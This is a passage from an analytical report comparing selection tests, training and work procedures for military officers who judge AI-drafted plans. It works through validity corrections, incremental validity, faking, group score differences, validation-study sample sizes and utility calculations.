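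The revision concerns corrections for range restriction. Many validity studies tested current employees whose employers had not selected them by test score, so their scores were almost as spread out as applicants' scores. Earlier reviews still applied large corrections to these studies, based on jobs where employers had hired by test score. If applicants' scores are as spread out as employees' scores, a correlation of 0.25 should stay at 0.25, but a correction that assumes applicants' scores are 1.5 times as spread out raises it to 0.36.

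*Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends range restriction corrections for studies of current employees and disputes that the validity of ability tests is much lower than previously reported. Sackett and colleagues also conclude that selection procedures remain useful, but in their estimates structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same job-related questions, replace ability tests as the best single predictor. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) highlights that result in *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*.

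These estimates describe overall job performance, and nobody has established how well ability tests predict calibrated reliance on AI. The lower estimate leaves more of the variation in job performance unexplained, but a puzzle test would not necessarily explain it.

### What a CRT or numeracy test would add

How much a new test adds depends on its own validity and on its overlap with the old test. If *a* is the validity of the ability test, *b* is the validity of the new test and *c* is the correlation between the two tests, their combined validity is:

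combined validity = √((*a*² + *b*² − 2*abc*) ÷ (1 − *c*²))

Suppose an ability test predicts good use of AI advice with a validity of 0.31. The validities and overlaps in the table are assumptions, roughly consistent with the forecasting studies.

| Test added | Its validity alone | Correlation with the ability test | Combined validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeracy | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Cognitive reflection | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
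| AOT | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Numeracy adds almost nothing here, although its validity is twice that of AOT. With an overlap of 0.60 between numeracy and ability, people selected for ability would already tend to be numerate, and the overlap alone would give the numeracy test a validity of 0.19 (0.31 × 0.60). The overlap is likely to be large in practice because half of the AFQT is mathematics, including word problems that involve rates and percentages.

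The AFQT does not focus on judging probabilities, however, so problems about base rates and new evidence, like those in the Forecasting Proficiency Test, would be a better addition than more arithmetic. A service can check how much these problems add without retesting ability, by giving them to officers whose ability scores are already on file.

### Faking and forced choice

Faking an AOT questionnaire does harm mainly because some candidates exaggerate more than others, which changes their ranking. Suppose one candidate in five adds a standard deviation to their score and the rest answer honestly. If a service accepts the top fifth, the exaggerators will take about 46 percent of the places. Their share rises as the service accepts fewer candidates, so a self-report scale is least safe for the most competitive posts, where selection would otherwise help most.

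Forced-choice questions are the usual way to prevent candidates from agreeing with every desirable statement. The Tailored Adaptive Personality Assessment System (TAPAS) pairs statements that sound about equally flattering, and candidates must choose between them. A version for actively open-minded thinking (AOT) might ask an officer to choose between "I look for evidence that I am wrong" and "I finish what I start."

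The forced-choice format makes faking harder but not impossible. A candidate for a post vetting AI plans could guess that the service wants the first answer. The evidence on AOT also comes from scales on which people rated one statement at a time, so a service would have to show that the forced-choice version measures the same trait and has predictive value.

### Familiar puzzles and coaching

The best-known CRT puzzles are widely available online, so a service would have to write new ones and keep them secret, as test agencies do with ability tests. If a computer draws a different set for each candidate from a large bank of questions, a leak of some questions does less damage.

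New questions only partly solve the problem, because candidates can also learn the trick behind them. A candidate coached to expect that the obvious answer is always wrong will check every time, at least during the test. Mixing in similar-looking problems whose obvious answer is right would help, since coached candidates could no longer assume there was a trap. It would also make the test more like working with real advice, which is mostly sound.

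Coaching does less harm when it teaches the skill being tested. An officer who prepares for a work-sample test by finding errors in dozens of machine-drafted plans has learned something useful for the job.

### Score differences between groups

Ability tests in the United States show average differences between racial and ethnic groups, and men scored higher on average than women in Frederick's original CRT study. Even moderate differences in average scores can lead to large differences in pass rates when few candidates pass. If two equally large groups differ by half a standard deviation and a service takes the top fifth overall, about 27 percent of the higher-scoring group and about 13 percent of the other will pass. The lower pass rate is then about half the higher one, and US regulators of civilian employment treat anything below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign.

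*Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* revisits, because of the revision by Sackett and colleagues, how much performance employers would lose by giving ability tests less weight. If the tests predict performance less well than employers thought, the loss would be smaller than the large one that defenders of the tests used to warn about.

The case for adding a CRT or numeracy test to an ability test is even weaker, because the added test could widen the gap between groups while barely improving prediction. A work sample may also show group differences, but a service can defend it more easily because it consists of tasks from the job.

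### Officers already selected for ability

Range restriction makes reasoning tests less useful among officers, but officers may still differ in how well they judge a machine's output. The West Point data allow only a rough check, but cadets' practice scores in the aircraft task varied almost as much as the public's, with standard deviations of 23 and 25 percentage points respectively.

Much of that spread is luck, because each person had only five practice rounds. Removing the chance variation expected from five two-choice questions leaves a standard deviation of about 15 points among cadets and 13 among the public. Although West Point selects its students carefully, cadets differed in this skill at least as much as the public did. A test of the task itself could therefore distinguish between officers who would score the same on a general ability test.

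AOT may also vary among officers, since armed forces have not selected for it directly. Promotion could have favoured it, or worked against it if, for instance, boards reward officers who sound certain. Giving the scale to one staff college class would show how widely scores vary.

### The missing criterion

Settling any of these objections requires a criterion, the measure of performance that a selection test is supposed to predict. Armed forces record training grades, supervisors' ratings and promotions, but they do not routinely record whether officers followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong, so nobody can calculate how well any test predicts that.

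Existing personnel records are a poor substitute for a direct measure of calibrated reliance on AI. A supervisor who likes fast staff work may give a high rating to an officer who approves every AI-generated draft. Military Times reports that the US Army is using AI in its promotion boards to screen out uncompetitive candidates, but faster screening does not help identify officers with calibrated reliance if their records don't show how they handle AI advice.

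Operational results are also hard to use. If an officer rejects a plan, nobody carries it out, so its quality may remain unknown. A bad plan that is carried out may still succeed because the enemy made a mistake. Independent experts can instead judge the plan using only what was knowable at the time, but they must not know what the officer decided or how the operation ended.

*AI for military decision making*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends that units appoint officers to document AI flaws and users' mistakes, as the services already do for accidents. That would be a useful start, but accident reports mainly capture bad advice that someone followed. They omit good advice that someone rejected and all the correct decisions. A service that validated its selection tests against such reports would favour officers who reject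 all AI advice.

For each decision, a better log would record the officer's own view before seeing the advice, the advice, the action taken and a later expert verdict. Recording the officer's initial view would slow the work, so a headquarters might do it only for a random sample of decisions.

### A validation study

A service can measure reliance without waiting for such logs, by running an exercise built on the work sample proposed earlier. Officers on a staff course could each assess 60 short machine-drafted plans, 40 of them sound and 20 flawed. They would first take the candidate tests: numeracy, new cognitive reflection puzzles, an AOT scale and an expert-written test of professional knowledge. The service would add the ability scores it already holds.

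The main score should count both errors, accepting a flawed plan and rejecting a sound one, weighted by the harm each would do and by how often the real tool is wrong. Otherwise participants could score well just by being suspicious, because the exercise contains a high share of flawed plans. Researchers should set the weights before they see any results. They should also report the two error rates separately, so that readers can easily tell if the test merely picks out sceptics.

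The number of officers needed depends on the size of the correlation. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation *r* with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the usual approximation is:

officers needed = 3 + (2.8 ÷ *z*)², where *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*))

| Correlation to detect | Officers needed |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | about 350 |
| 0.10 | about 780 |
| 0.07 | about 1,600 |

The last row is the most relevant to a CRT, because the CRT's correlation with forecasting accuracy fell to 0.07 among people with the same Raven's score. It is therefore much easier to show that a test predicts reliance than to show that it improves on an ability test. The Israeli experiments had more than 2,000 participants, so samples of this size are possible, but recruiting one would probably require several staff colleges or several years of classes.

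Noisy exercise scores would further increase the number of officers needed. If only half of the variation in scores reflected stable differences between officers, a true correlation of 0.15 would appear as 0.11, and the study would need about 700 officers instead of 350. With twenty flawed plans, an officer's rejection rate can be estimated only to within about 22 percentage points either way, so giving each officer more plans may be easier than recruiting more officers. Testing four traits at once requires a stricter significance threshold, which raises the number of officers needed to detect a correlation of 0.15 from about 350 to about 490.

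To study faking, researchers could tell a random half of the officers that their questionnaire answers may affect their next posting, provided that this is true. If AOT predicts reliance only among the officers who were not told this, the measure is useful for research but not for selection.

The service should then post officers without regard to their scores and, a year later, compare the scores with a sample of the officers' logged decisions. If it used the scores to fill the posts, it would have no decisions from the low scorers and could not tell whether rejecting them was right.

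## Selection and training compared in the same units

A test's validity and a course's effect on Brier scores are hard to compare until both are in the same units. The usual unit is the standard deviation, here of forecasting accuracy. An officer one standard deviation above average is at about the 84th percentile. The gains calculated from the tournament are in forecasting accuracy, because nobody has measured the equivalent gains for reliance on AI.

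### The gain from selection

The standard formula for what a service gains by choosing people with a test is:

average gain = validity × mean standard score of those selected

The gain is how much more accurate the selected people are, on average, than people picked at random from the same candidates. Validity is the correlation between test scores and accuracy. A standard score is how many standard deviations someone's test score is above the candidates' average.

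If scores follow a bell curve, the average standard score of the people selected depends only on the share of applicants accepted. *Evaluation of Economic Claims*, a chapter of a National Academies review of an employment test, puts this average at 1.76 when an employer accepts one applicant in ten and 0.20 when it accepts nine in ten. The average is 1.09 for one in three and 0.35 for four in five.

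Mellers and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between accuracy and the combination of ability, political knowledge and actively open-minded thinking (AOT). Accepting the top third of candidates on that combination raises average accuracy by 0.31 × 1.09 = 0.34 standard deviations.

| Basis for selection | Validity | Four in five accepted | One in three accepted | One in ten accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
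| AOT alone | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Ability, knowledge and AOT | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy in an earlier season | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.79 |

The formula gives the gain over choosing people at random, which few employers do. The National Academies committee therefore counted only the validity that a test adds to existing procedures. If a service already selects on something like Raven's matrices (validity 0.23), adding the CRT, numeracy and AOT raises validity to about 0.25. When selecting one in three, the gain is about 0.02 standard deviations. Adding political knowledge as well would gain about 0.09.

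Optimistic inputs can greatly inflate the result. A report for the US Employment Service claimed that referring applicants in order of test score would have gained employers almost $80 billion a year in 1980. It assumed a validity of 0.5 and jobs for one applicant in ten. Using a lower validity, smaller differences in productivity between workers and more realistic selection ratios, the committee estimated a gain of $1.5 billion to $10 billion. It considered even those figures highly speculative.

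### The gain from training and teamwork

For two groups of equal size, a correlation *r* between group membership and accuracy converts to a difference in standard deviations:

difference = 2*r* ÷ √(1 − *r*²)

The tournament's correlation of 0.17 for training becomes 0.35, and its 0.30 for teamwork becomes 0.63. (These are standard deviations within each group. In standard deviations of the whole sample, which the selection formula uses, they are 0.34 and 0.60.)

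Training everyone therefore gained about as much as accepting the top third of candidates on the combined measures. Sampling error alone could put the training figure between about 0.2 and 0.5, so the two are effectively tied. A service that selected on an AOT questionnaire alone would need more than a thousand candidates for each post to match the gain from training.

The training figure may be slightly too low. Some forecasters changed conditions between the two seasons, which probably reduced the measured difference between trained and untrained people. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite a later tournament in which people who chose to complete optional training were 0.42 standard deviations more accurate than those who did not. The tournament's researchers attributed most of this difference to the training and some to better forecasters choosing to take it.

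The teamwork figure is harder to apply to a headquarters. The teams had about 15 members who worked together on a website and learned how to explain a forecast, criticise one constructively and demand good evidence. The comparison group worked alone, but staff officers rarely do, so a service could gain only the difference between its existing teams and better ones. Going by the published path coefficients, about a third of the teams' advantage came from updating more often and spending longer on each question, and an officer with only minutes to judge a plan could do little of either.

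None of these gains carries over directly to reliance on advice. If, as assumed earlier, forecasting skill is the only link between them and correlates at 0.3 with good use of advice, a gain of about 0.35 in forecasting skill corresponds to a gain of about 0.10 in use of advice. For a course, this estimate also assumes that improving forecasting skill improves the use of advice.

### Pool size, fading and turnover

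The selection figures assume a large pool. When three candidates compete for a single post, the best scorer's expected standard score is 0.85, not 1.09, so the gain at a validity of 0.31 falls from 0.34 to 0.26. With two candidates, the gain is 0.17. If the best of three turns the job down, the runner-up is on average no better than a random pick.

A better test helps more than a moderately larger pool of candidates. Atanasov and Himmelstein report a correlation of 0.50 between accuracy and an 18-item scale of coherence, meaning how closely someone's probability judgements follow the rules of probability. Selecting the top third of candidates on that scale would raise average accuracy by 0.55 standard deviations. But the correlation comes from a small study with 11 forecasting questions, and it would probably be lower among officers, whose scores may vary less.

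If officers differ less in accuracy than the tournament's forecasters did, range restriction also makes an improvement of one standard deviation smaller in absolute terms. It would not reduce the benefit of a course that lowered every officer's Brier score by the same amount.

The effect of training may fade. If the forecasting course lost a quarter of its effect, as the debiasing game did, its gain would fall to 0.26. Selecting on the combined measures would then work better than training if a service could reject more than about half of its candidates.

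Turnover matters most when a unit runs a course only once. Matthews, Looper and Engquist (1990), in *Applicability of Utility Models to the Evaluation of Military Manpower and Personnel*, note that US Air Force assignments seldom exceed four years. With four-year postings, a quarter of the original trainees leave each year and none remain after four. A gain of 0.35 then averages about 0.17 across the unit over those four years.

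A single round of selection would suffer the same loss, so a unit has to repeat whichever method it uses for new arrivals. But many people who leave move to similar jobs elsewhere in the force, so the service still benefits from their training even though the unit no longer does.

### The cost of each route

Matthews and colleagues subtract the cost of testing from the value of the gain. For training, they use the same method but replace the selection term with a course's measured effect. One of their examples is a questionnaire about recruits' job interests with a validity of only 0.053. Because it cost about $20 a person and could go to 55,000 recruits a year, they estimated a net benefit of almost $13 million a year, or $234 a recruit. They warn against taking such dollar figures literally, but the example shows that a cheap test can be worth its cost even if its validity is low.

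Officers' time is easier to count. The tournament's tests took about two hours, so filling a post takes about six hours of candidates' time if one candidate in three is accepted, and about 20 hours if one in ten is. The forecasting course took no more than an hour per person, although somebody has to write it and keep it up to date.

Shorter tests narrow that difference. The quick tests that Merkle and colleagues studied took 17 minutes, so testing ten candidates would take less than three hours in total. Reusing ability scores already on file takes almost no time.

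Selection has another drawback that hours don't measure. A candidate rejected for a low score may be the only one who speaks the right language or knows the region. A course doesn't force a service to choose between those skills and a high score.

### Whether the two gains add

If selection and training work independently, their gains add. Accepting one candidate in three on the combined measures and then training those selected would gain about 0.34 + 0.35 = 0.69 standard deviations.

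The tournament seems to support this. Mellers and colleagues reported a multiple correlation of 0.45 for dispositions, training and teamwork together. If the two sets of predictors were unrelated, their separate correlations of 0.31 and 0.34 would combine to √(0.31² + 0.34²) = 0.46, almost the same figure.

But random assignment makes training nearly unrelated to traits, whether or not the gains from selection and training add together. A multiple correlation does not show whether the course helped low scorers more than high scorers. The training trials, which are a better guide, found no consistent overlap between the two gains but were too small to rule it out.

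Overlap is most likely when a course teaches what the test measures. If a service selects officers for their understanding of base rates and then gives them a lesson on base rates, the lesson will partly repeat what they already know. If training halved the validity of the combined measures, selection and training together would produce a gain of about 0.52 instead of 0.69.

Practice could have a similar effect. If practice caused the Raven's correlation to fall from 0.22 to 0.10 during the tournament, it also cut the gain from accepting the top third of candidates on Raven's from 0.24 to 0.11. Selecting for reasoning ability would then help most in short postings.

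### The case for selecting talent

Accurate forecasters tend to remain accurate. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite evidence that the accuracy of a crowd's combined forecast may depend more on its members' skill than on how organisers collect or combine their estimates. With enough resources, they would start with thousands of forecasters and keep the top 2 percent after a season of scored questions. They add that accurate forecasters tend to do well on other quantitative and logical problems, so a service could use them in more than one kind of post.

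In *Noise* (2021), a book about unwanted variation in judgement, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein advise organisations to look for judges who are intelligent and open-minded as well as expert. They also want these judges to follow procedures, such as forming independent opinions before a discussion.

Both works favour choosing people carefully, but the forecasting evidence gives little support to choosing them by questionnaire. Atanasov and Himmelstein use "talent" to mean consistently demonstrated skill, which may be partly learned. They suggest reasoning tests as a first screen when thousands of people apply and the organisers can work with only some of them. They expect the tests to become less useful as forecasts accumulate.

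### The case for training everyone

Training can raise accuracy across a whole force without a surplus of candidates, and the evidence for it comes from randomised trials.

In a study of AI advice, Ma and colleagues found that people whose self-confidence had been calibrated were more likely than others to follow whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. Their final decisions were more accurate than the AI alone, which was right 75 percent of the time, while people without calibration did not beat the AI. However, the calibrated group was already right 78 percent of the time before seeing the advice, so part of the improvement came from their own better judgement.

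Andrew Caplin's team also favours training. In *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (2026), an INFORMS press release about the team's study, co-author Daniel Martin calls calibration "a skill" and says that even short interventions can improve it, though their experiment did not test this.

A course could also correct beliefs about the tool. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a firm that pays for an AI system whose results depend on workers' effort. In the model, correcting workers' beliefs benefits the firm most reliably when they overrate the AI, and the benefit grows with the size of their error and the scale of the system. Correcting beliefs sometimes benefits the firm more than a larger AI model would. These theoretical results suggest that a course on a tool's actual error rate would be most useful to officers who trust it too much. Ma's intervention,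 which addressed people's self-confidence, did not reduce overreliance, so a service might need to teach officers to judge both the tool and themselves.

### The case for changing the work

Teamwork had a larger effect than training in the tournament, and a good procedure also stays in place when staff leave. Matching the effect of teamwork by selecting on the combined measures would require about 18 candidates for each post.

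The experiment in *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* allows a rough comparison of gains in accuracy on decisions made with AI. With the experiment's coefficients, the selection formula predicts that choosing the most able third of participants would raise accuracy by about 2.0 percentage points, and that choosing the best-calibrated third among equally able people would raise it by about 1.6 points. If participants had accepted every AI recommendation, their average accuracy would have risen by about four points.

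A headquarters that adopted such a rule would have to keep checking the tool's accuracy, especially after a software update or when an enemy began using decoys. The rule could also vary by type of plan. Officers might accept routine supply schedules by default but review any plan that puts people at risk.

Incentives are less well tested. The tournament paid everyone who met the participation requirements the same amount, $150 for the first season and $250 for the second, so it cannot show what paying for accuracy would do. Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiment paid for correct answers, but only in combination with feedback. An armed force can't easily pay a bonus for each correct decision, so scored exercises are more practical.

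### Posts filled by rotation

Many staff posts go to whoever has the right rank and is due to move. If a service can pass over only one officer in ten, selecting on the combined measures gains about 0.06 standard deviations, and selecting on AOT gains 0.02. Training each new arrival gains several times as much, even if much of the effect fades.

A service could still use test scores to assign officers to posts. Suppose 300 officers are due to fill 100 posts that vet AI plans and 200 other staff posts. Giving the vetting posts to the top third on the combined measures raises accuracy there by 0.34 standard deviations but lowers it in the other posts by 0.17. If accuracy matters equally in every post, the force gains nothing overall, because 100 × 0.34 equals 200 × 0.17. If it matters half as much in the other posts, the net gain is half the gain in the vetting posts.

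The National Academies committee made the same point about the whole economy. Everyone needs a job somewhere, so testing helps overall only when it matches people to the jobs where their abilities make the most difference. A service would therefore have to show that good judgement makes more difference in vetting AI plans than in the posts its best officers would otherwise fill.

Changing how the work is done suits these posts well, because each new arrival joins a team whose procedures are already in place. For instance, a headquarters could require every officer who takes up a post to record their own view before seeing the AI's plan.

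### Specialist posts with many applicants

A small cell that checks AI plans for a whole command might attract ten applicants for each place, which would make selection much more useful. Selecting on the combined measures would gain 0.54 standard deviations, and selecting on accuracy in an earlier season of forecasting would gain 0.79. Adding the training gain to the 0.79 gives 1.14, if the gains are independent.

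Few applicants will have a season of scored forecasts, so a work-sample test using machine-drafted plans is more practical. The test's validity is unknown, but if one applicant in ten is selected, it would need a validity of only about 0.20 to match the gain from training.

The applicants may also differ from officers in general. If only people who are confident with AI apply, the best judges of its plans may not be among them. A service could invite officers who did well in exercises to apply, instead of waiting for volunteers.

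Training is still worthwhile after strict selection because it costs little for a small group. Good teamwork is also worthwhile, and the tournament's organisers arranged it even for their best forecasters.

### Excluding only the lowest scorers

A low cutoff avoids most of the fine distinctions that a weak test can't make. It also suits most of the reasoning tests studied by Merkle and colleagues, which were better at screening than at ranking.

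Turning away the bottom tenth on the combined measures produces a small average gain of 0.06 standard deviations. In a study of US park rangers that Matthews and colleagues review, choosing the highest scorers was also worth more than using a cutoff at or below the average score.

A test cutoff would miss most of the weakest forecasters, so preventing the worst mistakes is a poor reason to accept its small average gain. At a validity of 0.31, excluding the lowest-scoring tenth would remove only about 22 percent of the weakest tenth of forecasters, and about eight in ten of the people excluded would not belong to that weakest tenth. A low score is therefore a better reason to give someone a work sample than to reject them.

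### Directing extra training

A test's errors do less harm when it is used to assign extra training than when it is used to select officers, because an officer wrongly flagged loses an hour rather than a post. Officers also have less reason to fake a good score, although a busy one might do so to avoid the class.

An ability score may be a poor guide to who will benefit from calibration training, so a service may gain little by training low scorers first. The less able people in Caplin's experiment tended to be worse calibrated, but less able forecasters did not reliably gain more from the tournament's course.

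Testing the skill the course teaches would be more direct. Officers could rate their confidence in each answer during a work sample, and those whose ratings were furthest from their results could take the calibration course. Others might know their own limits but misjudge the tool, and they would need practice with its errors instead.

### Deciding whom to pair

Test scores could also help a headquarters decide who reviews plans together. Suppose two officers each catch 60 percent of flawed plans and two others each catch 20 percent. Either member of a pair can reject a plan, and the two decide independently.

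| Pairing | Flawed plans missed by each pair | Average caught |
|---|---|---|
| Strong with strong, weak with weak | 16 percent and 64 percent | 60 percent |
| Each strong officer with a weak one | 32 percent and 32 percent | 68 percent |

Mixed pairs catch more errors because a second strong reviewer often finds the same ones as the first. If each officer also rejects 5 percent of sound plans, each pair will reject almost 10 percent of them, however the headquarters pairs the officers. If the tool is accurate, the harm from those rejections could outweigh the benefit of catching more errors.

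The advantage of mixed pairs also depends on the officers judging the plan separately. If the weaker officer defers to the stronger, the pair catches only the flaws the stronger officer would have caught alone. If both ask the same AI system to check the plan, they may miss the same flaw.
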